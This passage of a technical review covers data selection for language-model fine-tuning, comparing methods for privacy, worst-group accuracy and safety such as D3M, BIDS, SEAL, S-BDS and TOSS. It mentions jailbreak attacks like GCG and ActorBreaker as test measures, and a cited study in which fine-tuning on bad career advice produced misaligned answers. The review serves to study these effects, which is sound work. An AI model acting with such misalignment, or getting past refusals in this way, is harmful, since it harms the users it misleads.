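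The figures with noise may understate the leakage, because the attacker prepared on scores without noise, and one who allowed for it might do better. As described, the noise for the nearest-target method is also calibrated to the score of a single public image, but the attacker sees millions of scores that all depend on the same private records. Averaging avoids this problem because the developer adds noise once, to the average, and the privacy guarantee covers everything computed from the noisy average. The guarantee no longer covers the whole process if the developer uses the private records again, for instance to choose a checkpoint.

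Wahdany and colleagues leave the cost in usefulness open, but their formula for the noise gives an idea of it. With gradients clipped to length $C$, each entry of the average over $n$ targets gets noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{2C}{n\,\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

When $\varepsilon = 10$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and gradients are compressed to 8,192 numbers, as in LESS, the noise vector for 1,000 targets is about 9% as long as the longest possible average gradient. For nine targets, it is nearly ten times as long as that gradient, so the noisy target would point in an almost random direction. The small target sets that make gradient selection attractive are therefore the hardest to protect by adding noise.

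**Pool records.** Training privately on the selected data does not automatically protect the pool. The privacy guarantee compares training sets that differ in one record, but adding one record to the pool can change which others the developer selects. This is a real possibility with LESS, since Yang and colleagues found that changing the warm-up examples replaced more than half of the top 500 in a typical comparison. They changed the whole warm-up sample, not one record, but the guarantee has to hold in the worst case. To cover the pool, the developer would have to make the warm-up and the selection rule private too, or score with a model trained on other data and account for how one candidate can displace another.

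## Selecting data for the worst-served group

A model can refuse harmful requests and keep its training records private but still work badly for some of its users. Preventing this is one of several aims that developers call robustness. Even performance across groups means that the model serves its worst-served group nearly as well as everyone else. Stability under changed inputs means that the model still works when the data shifts, as when a model trained on records from one state has to handle records from another. Resistance to adversarial inputs, such as prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, means that it is hard to cause a mistake by deliberately altering an input.

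Each aim needs its own target. Even performance across groups has the clearest selection methods, though researchers have tested them mostly on classifiers.

### How average loss can hide a group

CelebA-Age is a set of 50,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled "young" or "old". Old men and young women outnumber old women and young men by four to one. A classifier that used only gender would therefore label 80% of the photographs correctly but misclassify every old woman and young man.

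Validation loss has the same blind spot if the validation set has the same mix:

$$L = 0.8\,L_{\text{majority}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{minority}}$$

Suppose a selected dataset strengthens the gender shortcut, so that the majority's loss falls by 0.10 and the minority's rises by 0.30. If the majority makes up 80% of the target set, the average loss changes by −0.08 + 0.06 = −0.02, which looks like an improvement. With equal weights, the average would rise by 0.10. Rebalancing the target set is the simplest remedy, but a large gain for one group can still outweigh a loss for another in the average.

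### Removing the examples that hurt a group most

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues built D3M to improve accuracy on the worst group by removing training examples. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer on each validation example.
2. Average these estimates within each group, which gives training example $i$ a score $\tau_g(i)$ for every group $g$.
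3. Combine the scores into $A_i = \sum_g w_g\,\tau_g(i)$, where the weight $w_g$ is larger for groups with higher loss.
4. Remove every example with a negative $A_i$ and retrain.

Jain and colleagues computed the estimates with TRAK and averaged them over 100 models, each trained on half of the data.

The D3M paper tests its method on four datasets in which a shortcut usually gives the right answer. In CelebA-Blond, the model predicts whether a person is blond, and 94% of the blond people are women. In Waterbirds, it classifies a bird as a land or water species, and most of the birds appear against a matching background. In MultiNLI, the only text dataset, it predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions contain words such as "not" more often than the other pairs do.

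The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M with inferred groups | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Repeat examples the first model got wrong | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Retrain last layer on balanced validation data | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
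| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Draw groups equally often in training | Both | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Remove data until groups are equal | Both | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Train on worst-group loss | Both | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, by 9 to 44 points. On CelebA-Age, it also raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 78.0% to 81.1%.

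Balancing CelebA-Age by removal discards 30,000 pictures. Jain and colleagues say in their introduction that D3M removed 2.4 times fewer, or about 12,500, but their results section gives 10,000. The two figures may describe different cut-offs, because removing every example with a negative score discards slightly more than the number that works best. Either way, D3M left nearly twice as much training data as balancing did, which may explain part of its lead over balancing. Drawing from the groups equally often, which discards nothing, matched D3M on this dataset but needs group labels for the training data.

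Many of the worst-scoring pictures had wrong labels, such as "blond" for grey hair. Jain and colleagues also tried removing whole categories that scored badly, including "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. Removing five such categories raised worst-group accuracy to only 68.4%, so scoring individual examples was worth the extra effort.

The version without group labels assumes that a hidden group depends on different training examples from the rest of the data. For each validation example, it lists the estimated effect of every training example. It then finds the direction in which these lists vary most and splits the validation examples along it. The resulting groups worked about as well as real labels on CelebA-Age and MultiNLI, but gave accuracies about six points lower on the other two datasets. For MultiNLI, however, Jain and colleagues inspected several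 directions and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation, which required knowing to look for negation.

They also used this version on ImageNet, a large image collection with no group labels. It raised accuracy on strawberries that were not on a plate from 35.6% to 50.5%, and overall accuracy barely changed. The result is encouraging, but it is based on 50 test pictures of strawberries.

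### When balancing classes makes the worst group worse

Developers without group labels often balance the classes instead. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that this can lower worst-group accuracy. For example, the Waterbirds image dataset has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, and landbirds shown over water are a small group within the larger class. Randomly removing landbirds until the classes are the same size leaves only about 30% of that group.

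The same procedure helped on CelebA-Blond, where the small group is blond men. They belong to the smaller class, so balancing keeps all of them and raises their share of the data. Whether removal helps depends on which class contains the small group, and a developer without group labels may not know that.

Keeping all the data and repeating examples from the smaller class can fail too. LaBonte and colleagues tried this on CelebA-Blond and when fine-tuning the language model BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, and giving the smaller class a larger weight in the loss had the same effect. They think the models overfitted to the few minority examples, which training repeated or weighted heavily. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

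On CivilComments, combining removal with repetition worked better than either alone. LaBonte and colleagues removed non-toxic comments until they outnumbered toxic ones by three to one, instead of nearly eight to one, and then drew both classes equally often. This gave 77.6% accuracy on the worst group.

### One score for each class

D3M combines the group scores into one number, so it doesn't show which groups an example helps and which it hurts. In *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) keep a separate score for each class. If there are two classes, an example with two positive scores helps both, one with two negative scores hurts both, and one with mixed signs helps one class and hurts the other.

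Examples that each involve a trade-off can help every class when combined. If one example has scores (3, −1) for two classes and another has (−1, 3), keeping both gives (2, 2). But if every example's scores lie on the line through (1, −1), (2, −2) and (−3, 3), any gain for one class is an equal loss for the other. The model is then on the Pareto frontier, where no class can improve without another getting worse.

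To test the scores, Nahin and colleagues removed the most helpful or most harmful tenth of the examples for each class and retrained. They report a rank correlation above 0.8 between the predicted and actual changes in class accuracy, both for CIFAR-10 pictures and for BERT on short texts labelled by emotion. Class-wise scores can therefore work for at least one kind of language-model fine-tuning.

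The evidence that the scores can improve a weak class without hurting others is less convincing. Nahin and colleagues used them to weight each CIFAR-10 example during one more epoch of training. Accuracy on the two classes they targeted rose from 69.9% to 81.1% and from 66.7% to 74.3%. But they give no figures for an ordinary epoch at that point, and class accuracies moved a lot without intervention. Later in the same table, accuracy on one class rose from 65.1% to 74.1% in an ordinary epoch. The class with the lowest accuracy was not a target, and its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 63.2%.

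A second test had the right control, comparing an ordinary epoch with the same epoch repeated using the new weights. Three classes that had lost accuracy in the ordinary epoch scored 1.1 to 2.4 points higher with the new weights. On a subset of ImageNet the gains were larger, up to 13.1 points for a targeted class, but three other classes lost between 6.3 and 9.8 points. A developer can use the scores to find such trade-offs, though using them does not remove the trade-offs.

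### Fairness gaps, changed data and attacks

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, applied influence functions to all three kinds of robustness, mostly with logistic regression. For fairness, their main target is the gap in average predictions between two groups $a$ and $b$:

$$F(\theta) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid b]\,\big|$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of a positive label, such as a high income. They removed up to 5% of the training data from four datasets, including one of toxic comments. The gap shrank substantially, whereas removing random examples had little effect, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. This target is different from worst-group loss, however. A classifier can give two groups the same average prediction and still make many more mistakes about one of them.

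To study changed data, they trained on 18,000 census records from California in 2014 and tested on California in 2018 and on Michigan in both years. They computed the target on a sample from the new setting and removed 600 training records. This made the simple classifier competitive on fairness with methods designed for such shifts. The approach needs a sample of the new data, so it can't prepare a model for a change that nobody foresaw.

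Their results on adversarial inputs are weaker than they look. The attack moves an input $x$ across the boundary at which a linear classifier $f(x) = \theta^\top x + b$ changes its answer:

$$x' = x - \gamma\,\frac{f(x)}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta, \qquad f(x') = (1-\gamma)\,f(x)$$

Because $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the sign of $f$ always flips. In a small artificial example, removing ten of 150 training points raised accuracy on the attacked inputs from 1% to 42%. But the attacker had designed those inputs to fool the old classifier, and retraining moved the boundary. An attacker who repeated the calculation for the new classifier would again flip every prediction, whatever the training data. Chhabra and colleagues also test what they call an adaptive attacker, but the defender still removes data after the attack and the attacker does not respond. A fair test of an adversarial target has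 to run a new attack on each retrained model.

### What changes with language models

I found no test from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers selected fine-tuning examples for a generative language model by their effect on its worst-served group of users. The closest test treats tasks as groups. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected data for Llama 3 8B with seven benchmarks as targets. Influence scores were systematically higher for some benchmarks than for others. The LESS rule, which ranks each candidate by its score for the task it helps most, therefore chose mainly examples that scored highly for MMLU, but MMLU results did not improve.

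Their method, BIDS, first puts the scores for each validation example $j$ on a common scale:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the influence of candidate $i$ on $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation over all candidates. It then adds one candidate at a time, choosing the one whose score for some validation example most exceeds the average score of the data selected so far.

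With 10% of the pool, BIDS averaged 46.0 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 44.9 for random selection and 44.4 for LESS. About two thirds of the gain over random selection came from one instruction-following benchmark, where the score rose from 17.8 with random selection to 23.4 with BIDS. This was also the lowest-scoring benchmark, but BIDS balances influence across tasks without considering how well the model already does on each. With 15% of the pool, BIDS scored 1.5 points below random selection on BBH.

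A developer who adapts D3M to a language model would also need to put the groups' scores on a common scale, or the group with the largest scores would dominate regardless of its weight. Dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation does this and keeps zero as the boundary between helpful and harmful examples. Subtracting the mean as well would shift that boundary, and a candidate that harms a group would get a positive score if most other candidates harm it more.

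Chat requests could be grouped by language, dialect, subject or difficulty. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) train BERT-type models on a worst-group objective and form groups from the text, so a sentence with religious terms belongs to the religion group. This groups texts by the people they mention, who may not be the people using the model. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty. Both methods change how the model trains rather than which examples it trains on.

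The groups' losses also have to be comparable. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DoReMi, a method for choosing the mix of pre-training data, makes them comparable by subtracting a reference model's loss. A related method for fine-tuning, tDRO, does the same with a small model, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). tDRO sets each domain's share of the data and does not score individual examples.

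D3M computes its group weights once, from a model trained on all the data, so these weights may no longer favour the worst-served group after retraining. *GRAPE* (2025) handles this in pre-training by repeatedly shifting weight towards the tasks that are improving most slowly. A developer who selects fine-tuning data in advance could approximate this by selecting in two rounds and remeasuring every group's loss between them.

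The average gradient of a small group is hard to estimate accurately. Suppose the group's true average gradient has length 1 and the gradients of individual examples typically lie a distance of 10 from it. If the developer averages over $n$ examples, the typical error is $10/\sqrt{n}$. With 25 examples the error is 2, twice the length of the gradient the developer wants to measure. With 400 examples it is 0.5. D3M reduced other sources of noise by averaging over 100 models, which few developers could do with a language model.

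Noise also affects which group appears to be the worst. If 20 groups had the same true loss and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, the highest estimate would be about 0.19 too high on average, and the developer would be selecting data for a group picked by chance. In pre-training, *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that noisy losses make DoReMi's weights swing widely. A few faulty reference responses can have a similar effect, because worst-case objectives are sensitive to outliers. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes discarding a fraction of the examples with the highest loss to limit this effect. In a small group, those may be the requests that the model serves worst, so someone should read them before they are discarded. Writing more target examples for the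 group is slower, but it reduces the noise without discarding any requests.

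## Combining usefulness with a second target

A developer who selects data only for safety can end up with examples that are safe but useless. The harm score measures only how an example affects refusals, so an example that teaches the model nothing scores 0 and ranks as safer than a useful programming example that slightly weakens refusals. In the invented pool of five candidates, the harm contrast keeps D and E, which together leave validation loss unchanged.

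The risk is greatest when the developer keeps only a small share of the pool. SafeTulu reduced the models' ability only slightly, probably because its filter kept 80% of the pool. If a developer keeps only the safest 5%, the harm score determines nearly everything the model learns. The same applies to a privacy score or a worst-group score.

Developers commonly combine usefulness with a second target in one of four ways. They can take a weighted sum of the two scores, optimise one target while limiting the other, filter by one score and then rank by the other, or use bilevel selection, which learns a weight for every training example.

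### One weight for two targets

The simplest combined score subtracts a multiple of the harm score from the validation score:

$$s_w(z) = s_{\text{val}}(z) - w\,s_{\text{harm}}(z)$$

For candidate A this gives 0.95 − 0.2w, and for D it gives −0.30 + 1.6w. D therefore ranks last when w is zero and rises as w grows. With a budget of two, the choice changes three times:

| Weight w | Pair kept | Total validation score | Total harm score |
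|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | A and B | 2.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | A and C | 1.85 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 to 3.25 | A and D | 0.65 | −1.4 |
| Above 3.25 | D and E | 0.00 | −1.6 |

When w passes 0.5, the developer swaps C for D, giving up 1.2 units of validation score to lower the harm score by 2.4. This is a good trade only if avoiding one unit of harm is worth at least half a unit of validation score. The developer can't work that out from the pool, because it depends on who will use the model and how much a harmful answer could hurt them, so setting w to 1 is a value judgement.

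The effect of a given w also depends on the scale of the scores. If we sum the harm loss over the first ten tokens of each answer instead of averaging it, every harm score becomes ten times as large, and a weight of 0.3 selects A and D instead of A and B.

A developer who gives both targets equal weight still has to decide how to put them on the same scale, and that decision can change the selection. Dividing each set of scores by its standard deviation and then using equal weights is the same as setting w to about 0.498 in the original units, which keeps A and C. Scaling both target gradients to length one is the same as setting w to about 0.559, which keeps A and D.

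The standard deviation also depends on the pool. Adding a batch of very harmful examples spreads out the harm scores, so dividing by their standard deviation makes each unit of harm count for less, which is probably the opposite of what the developer would want.

### How raw scores favour some tasks

The scale problem is large in real data. Dai and colleagues selected 28,857 examples with the LESS rule, which favoured MMLU. Of these, 9,304 had their greatest influence on MMLU and only 280 on the instruction-following benchmark. Average influence across the whole pool was also highest for MMLU, although the pool was mostly reasoning, mathematics and programming data.

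Selecting examples by the sum of their raw influence on all the validation examples did worse than random selection. With a 10% budget, the models averaged 44.6 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 44.9 for random selection. With a 15% budget, they averaged 44.9, compared with 45.7. The validation examples with the largest scores dominate the sum, even though all of them nominally have the same weight.

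Dai and colleagues also tested how much standardising the scores helps by itself. They ranked candidates by their highest influence on any single validation example, with and without standardising. Standardising raised the average by only 0.1 points with a 5% budget, but from 45.0 to 45.6 with 10% and from 45.0 to 45.7 with 15%. Choosing examples one at a time, as BIDS does, added another 0.3 to 0.4 points. These gains are small but consistent across budgets.

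Under this ranking rule, MMLU got too few examples when the raw scores were used. It accounted for 742 of the selected examples before standardising and 2,268 afterwards. So a task with high average influence doesn't always get too much data, because the amount also depends on how the selection rule combines the scores.

Dai and colleagues suggest that response length may be one cause of the differences in scale. Refusals are usually much shorter than ordinary answers, so a safety target and a usefulness target could easily differ in scale for the same reason.

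Even the final average depends on a choice about how much each benchmark counts. After four epochs on the 15% of the data chosen by BIDS, Llama 3 8B averaged 47.1, compared with 46.9 after one epoch on the full dataset. But the model trained on the full dataset did better on five of the seven benchmarks. The BIDS model had the higher average because it scored 5.9 points higher on instruction-following. A developer who mostly wanted a programming model would prefer the full dataset.

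### Limits and filters

A limit is often easier to justify than a weight. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) describes the general form for choosing prompts, where the developer maximises one measure, such as accuracy, while keeping the others above set thresholds. For data selection with a budget of $k$ examples, it becomes

$$\max_{S:\,|S|=k}\ \sum_{z\in S} s_{\text{val}}(z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{z\in S} s_{\text{harm}}(z) \le h$$

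With $h = 0.5$, the best pair in the invented pool is A and E, with a total validation score of 1.25 and a total harm score of 0.2. No value of $w$ selects this pair. E ranks above D only when $w$ is below 0.375 and above C only when $w$ is above 0.75, so at least one of C and D always ranks ahead of E. The pair is still a sensible compromise on the Pareto frontier, because no other pair is at least as good on both measures.

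This gap matters less in practice. When a developer selects thousands of examples, swapping one for another barely changes the totals, so the developer can adjust w until the selection just meets the limit and lose almost no usefulness.

The bigger weakness is that $h$ limits a sum of first-order estimates, not the trained model's behavior. After fine-tuning on the ordinary examples that conflicted least with refusals, Llama 3.1 8B still answered more than half of a set of harmful requests. A developer who needs to limit the behavior itself has to measure it after training and tighten $h$ if the model fails.

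Filtering followed by ranking applies the limit to each example separately. The developer discards every candidate above a harm cutoff and ranks the rest by validation score. In the invented pool, the best pair is A and C if the cutoff removes only the most harmful candidate, A and E if it removes the two most harmful, and D and E if it removes the three most harmful.

Filtering can never select the pair A and D, because any cutoff that keeps A also keeps E, which then ranks above D. D makes refusals much stronger, and the weighted sum and the limit on the total both count this, but a filter does not.

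Whether good records can offset harmful ones depends on the harm. Good refusal examples may well offset some that weaken refusals, but good records can't make up for a patient's leaked phone number, so filtering out each record above a harm cutoff suits privacy better. Filtering also requires only the order of the harm scores, not their scale. But the developer may filter out most of the useful data before considering usefulness.

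### SEAL and bilevel selection

A score for each example ignores how the selected examples work together. Bilevel selection tries to account for this by asking which weights on the training examples would produce a model that does well on a second objective. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, apply it to safety. They give each of the $N$ pool examples a weight $\sigma_i(\omega)$, where the weights are positive and add up to one, and solve

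$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(z_i^{\text{safe}},\,\theta^*(\omega)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(\omega)\,L(z_i,\theta)$$

The right-hand problem, called the lower level, fits the model to the weighted fine-tuning data. The left-hand problem, the upper level, adjusts the weights so that the fitted model has a low loss on $M$ safe examples.

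Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every change in the weights. The algorithm instead updates the model and the weights together, starting from a model that already refuses harmful requests:

1. Draw one safe example and one pool example $z_j$.
2. Update the model $\theta$ on both, with most of the emphasis on the safe example at first and more on the pool example in later epochs.
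3. Update a separate copy $\hat\theta$ on the pool example alone.
4. Change the weights by $\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\big[L(z_j,\theta) - L(z_j,\hat\theta)\big]\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

If $z_j$ has a loss of 2.0 under the model that also trains on safe examples and 1.5 under the copy that doesn't, learning the safe examples has made $z_j$ harder to fit, so its weight falls. At the end, the developer ranks the pool by weight and fine-tunes the original model on the top share.

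*Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) treats the loss on each pool example as a separate objective. Under its assumptions, bilevel selection has the same solution as taking all the models whose loss can't be lowered on every pool example at once and choosing the one with the lowest validation loss. The developer no longer has to pick a number like w, but still makes a value judgement when choosing the examples for the upper level.

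To save memory, Shen and colleagues dropped the copy in their main experiments and treated its loss as zero. An example's weight then falls in proportion to its own loss, so an example can lose weight just for being difficult, even if it doesn't conflict with safety. They justify the shortcut by assuming that a large model could fit every pool example almost perfectly. Taken literally, this assumption would make the weights irrelevant, because a model that fits every example is optimal under any positive weights. The method presumably works because training stops long before the model fits the pool that well.

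### What SEAL achieved

The main pool contained 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. Each selection method kept 80% of it. GPT-4 then compared the answers of each fine-tuned model with those of a model trained on the whole pool, so a score of 50% means no difference. HEx-PHI contains harmful requests, Anthropic HH tests both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the SlimOrca test measures usefulness. Merlinite is a seven-billion-parameter model derived from Mistral.

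| Method | HEx-PHI, Llama 3 8B | HH, Llama 3 8B | SlimOrca, Llama 3 8B | HEx-PHI, Merlinite | HH, Merlinite | SlimOrca, Merlinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| Whole pool plus safety examples | 64.5 | 58.0 | 54.2 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 53.6 |
| SEAL | 69.3 | 60.2 | 53.9 | 61.5 | 76.7 | 55.8 |
| SEAL plus safety examples | 77.3 | 67.2 | 53.9 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 53.8 |

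SEAL improved safety over random selection on both models without making them less useful. Adding a few safety examples to the whole pool, which needs no selector, came close to SEAL on harmful requests and did slightly better on Merlinite. Combining the two gave the best results on harmful requests for both models.

However, the experiment was a fairly easy test of combining two targets. The "safe" set was 112,000 other examples from SlimOrca, the same source as the useful part of the pool. An example that resembled the safe set was likely to be useful too, so the targets hardly conflicted. The budget also matched the share of ordinary instructions in the pool almost exactly, so a perfect selector could have kept nearly all of them and nothing else.

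Less training may account for some of the safety gain. In another test on Merlinite, Shen and colleagues used smaller models to learn the weights. Keeping the best 20% of the pool raised the safety win rate by 14.2 to 14.5 points over no selection, and keeping a random 20% raised it by 15.2. The selected data improved usefulness slightly more, by 3.3 to 4.7 points compared with 2.9 for the random data. Selection did help safety when they kept 80% of the pool, adding 15.7 to 19.1 points compared with 5.0 for random data.

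When the pool contained only ordinary instructions, SEAL did little. Llama 2 7B Chat won 52.6% of the HEx-PHI comparisons after training on the 90% that SEAL selected and 53.5% after training on a random 90%. The safe set in this test came from a cleaned version of Alpaca. This is an odd choice, because fine-tuning on Alpaca itself weakens refusals, and a low loss on harmless instructions is not evidence that the model refuses harmful ones.

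Learning the weights also takes a lot of compute. It took 14 hours with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and 20 hours with one of 3.8 billion, compared with 16 hours to fine-tune Merlinite on the whole pool. A developer who wants to try several safe sets would have to relearn the weights for each one, whereas LESS can reuse its stored gradients.

### A medical version

In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) use safe examples that fit the task much better. GPT-5.6 Sol first rated the risk to patients in 100,000 online exchanges with doctors, and only 28% of the doctors' answers counted as reasonably safe. It then rewrote 45,000 answers to avoid problems such as overconfident diagnoses while keeping the medical content. Clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten answers, which became the safe set. The pool contained the other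 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 high-risk originals.

Their method, S-BDS, adds one term to SEAL's objective. With SEAL on a pool like its original one, 5% of the examples ended up with 42% of the total weight. That makes the rest hard to rank, and part of the reason is visible in the formula for the weights. The step that changes an example's weight is proportional to the weight itself, so an example whose weight is near zero hardly moves again. S-BDS penalises uneven weights by adding

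$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total weight on example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This cut the share held by the top 5% to 13%.

Each selection method kept 20,000 of the 25,000 pool examples. Shi and colleagues measured medical ability with HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians, and safety as the share of safe answers on PatientSafetyBench. After training on the whole pool, Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.1 on HealthBench and gave safe answers 57.3% of the time. The HealthBench score and safe-answer rate were 14.6 and 62.9% with random selection, 18.9 and 64.7% with SEAL, and 19.0 and 69.3% with S-BDS. S-BDS improved safety without reducing medical ability, although random selection alone produced almost half of the safety gain. For Qwen 3 8B, S-BDS gave safe answers 85.6% of the time, compared with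 82.6% for SEAL, and the HealthBench scores were within half a point of each other.

The numbers again favour a method that can separate two planted groups, since the budget equals the number of rewritten answers in the pool.

In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues combined the safe set with the 20,000 selected examples and mixed this safer data with 50,000 unscreened exchanges. They directly varied the weight $\rho$, the probability that each training example comes from the safer data.

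| $\rho$ | HealthBench, Llama | Safe answers (%), Llama | HealthBench, Qwen | Safe answers (%), Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 38.0 | 33.5 | 69.7 |
| 0.25 | 20.5 | 42.7 | 33.9 | 71.9 |
| 0.5 | 21.3 | 55.6 | 34.2 | 78.5 |
| 0.75 | 20.1 | 64.2 | 33.2 | 82.6 |
| 1 | 19.8 | 74.7 | 33.0 | 86.3 |

Medical ability was highest at 0.5 for both models, and Shi and colleagues interpret the decline above 0.5 as a tradeoff for more safety. Going from 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama's HealthBench score by only 1.5 points and raised its share of safe answers by 19 points. They used one random seed, so some of the 1.5 points may be noise. Based on these figures, a developer of a chatbot for patients would have little reason to stop at 0.5.

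The targets probably conflict so little because the rewritten answers still contain useful medical advice. If the safe set consisted of refusals, a high weight would be much more likely to harm medical ability. The measured safety gains may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the answers to avoid the same five kinds of risk that PatientSafetyBench tests.

### Dropping parts of examples

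All of these methods keep or discard whole examples, even if only a few words in a useful answer weaken refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, select individual tokens instead. Their method, TOSS, fine-tunes one copy of the model on harmful exchanges and another on useful ones. Each response token $c_t$ then gets the score

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{harm}}(c_t\mid s,c_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{useful}}(c_t\mid s,c_{<t})$$

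If the harmful copy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the useful copy gives it 0.1, the score is about 1.4. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, the score is about −0.7. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the pool together and leaves the highest-scoring 10% out of the training loss.

This score is equivalent to a weighted sum. Adding and subtracting the original model's log-probability splits it into a harm part and a usefulness part, each with a weight of 1. Both parts have the same units, which avoids the most basic scaling problem. But Li and colleagues trained the harmful copy at ten times the learning rate of the useful one. Other things being equal, the higher rate moves the harmful copy's probabilities further from the original model's and gives the harm part more influence than the equal weights suggest.

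They also tested each part alone, which gives direct evidence that a second target isn't enough by itself. Using only the harmful copy made the final model safer but significantly less useful, and using only the useful copy didn't improve safety. Leaving out the first five tokens of every response also made the model safer but less useful, because those tokens contained information it needed for the task.

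The table compares TOSS with SEAL on Llama 3 8B, again by win rate against a model trained on the whole pool. The mixed pool is the one from the SEAL experiments. The harmless pool contains ordinary instructions and some innocent-looking examples that earlier researchers found could weaken refusals.

| Pool | Method | HEx-PHI | HH | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | SEAL | 68.8 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
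| Mixed | TOSS | 87.5 | 88.8 | 68.4 |
| Harmless | SEAL | 55.6 | 51.8 | 52.4 |
| Harmless | TOSS | 55.8 | 57.6 | 60.6 |

On the mixed pool, TOSS did far better than SEAL, but it had an advantage because its harmful copy was trained on the same collection of unsafe exchanges that supplied the harmful part of the pool, while SEAL was given no labelled harmful examples. A fairer test of token selection compares TOSS with a version that averages the scores over each example and discards whole examples. That version did substantially worse, so selecting individual tokens does seem to matter. On the harmless pool, TOSS kept its lead over SEAL in usefulness but had almost no advantage on harmful requests.

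The method also depends heavily on how many examples the harmful copy is trained on. When Li and colleagues trained it for Llama 2 on 1,300 harmful examples, the final model won 69.9% of the HEx-PHI comparisons. It won 56.0% with 1,000 examples and 43.8% with 500, which was worse than not selecting data at all. They fixed this by adding the pool examples with the most suspicious tokens to the harmful copy's training data and rescoring. After two rounds, all three versions won about 74%.

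Selecting tokens could also help with privacy, but the model would still use a phone number masked from the loss as context for the words that follow, so deleting the number from the text is safer.

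## Checking that the selected data did what was intended

An influence score is only a prediction, so a developer who has selected data by score still doesn't know how the trained model will behave. To find out, the developer needs to train several models and compare them, starting with the comparison that would show whether the ranking is useless.

### Retraining with examples removed

The basic test takes four training runs. One uses the whole pool, and the others leave out the highest-scored 20%, the lowest-scored 20% and a random 20%. If a high score means that an example makes bad behaviour more likely, the model should behave best without the highest-scored examples and worst without the lowest-scored ones, with random removal in between. If all three removals give much the same result, the ranking is not useful for this purpose.

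Removing data at random also shows how much of a benefit comes simply from training on less data. In the SafeTulu experiments, this accounted for about two fifths of the benefit for Llama 3.1 8B under the GCG attack.

*In2Core* adds a group of examples with scores nearest zero. Most of the pool had scores on the helpful side, so this group ranked close to the bottom and overlapped heavily with the lowest-ranked group. Models trained on the near-zero group sometimes did worse than models trained on the lowest-ranked one, but given the overlap, this doesn't necessarily mean the ranking failed. Dividing the pool into equal bands by rank avoids this overlap.

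Comparing one run per condition can easily mislead, so it is better to repeat each condition over several seeds. Paulo and colleagues found that removing the most influential fifth of the bad career advice lowered the misalignment rate by about five points. They sampled 440 answers from each model, so sampling alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of up to 3.4 points. They averaged 12 runs per condition, which cuts this standard error to about one point.

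The SafeTulu experiments used three runs per condition, which was enough to distinguish some effects from noise but not others. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the attack success rate under GCG fell by 10.7 points, more than six times the standard error of the difference. Under ActorBreaker it fell by 6.7 points, only about 1.5 times the standard error.

The developer should repeat the scoring as well as the training. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same examples with different seeds of the same model, the rank correlations were between 0.75 and 0.85. Two equally valid rankings can therefore differ on whether to include many of the examples near the cutoff.

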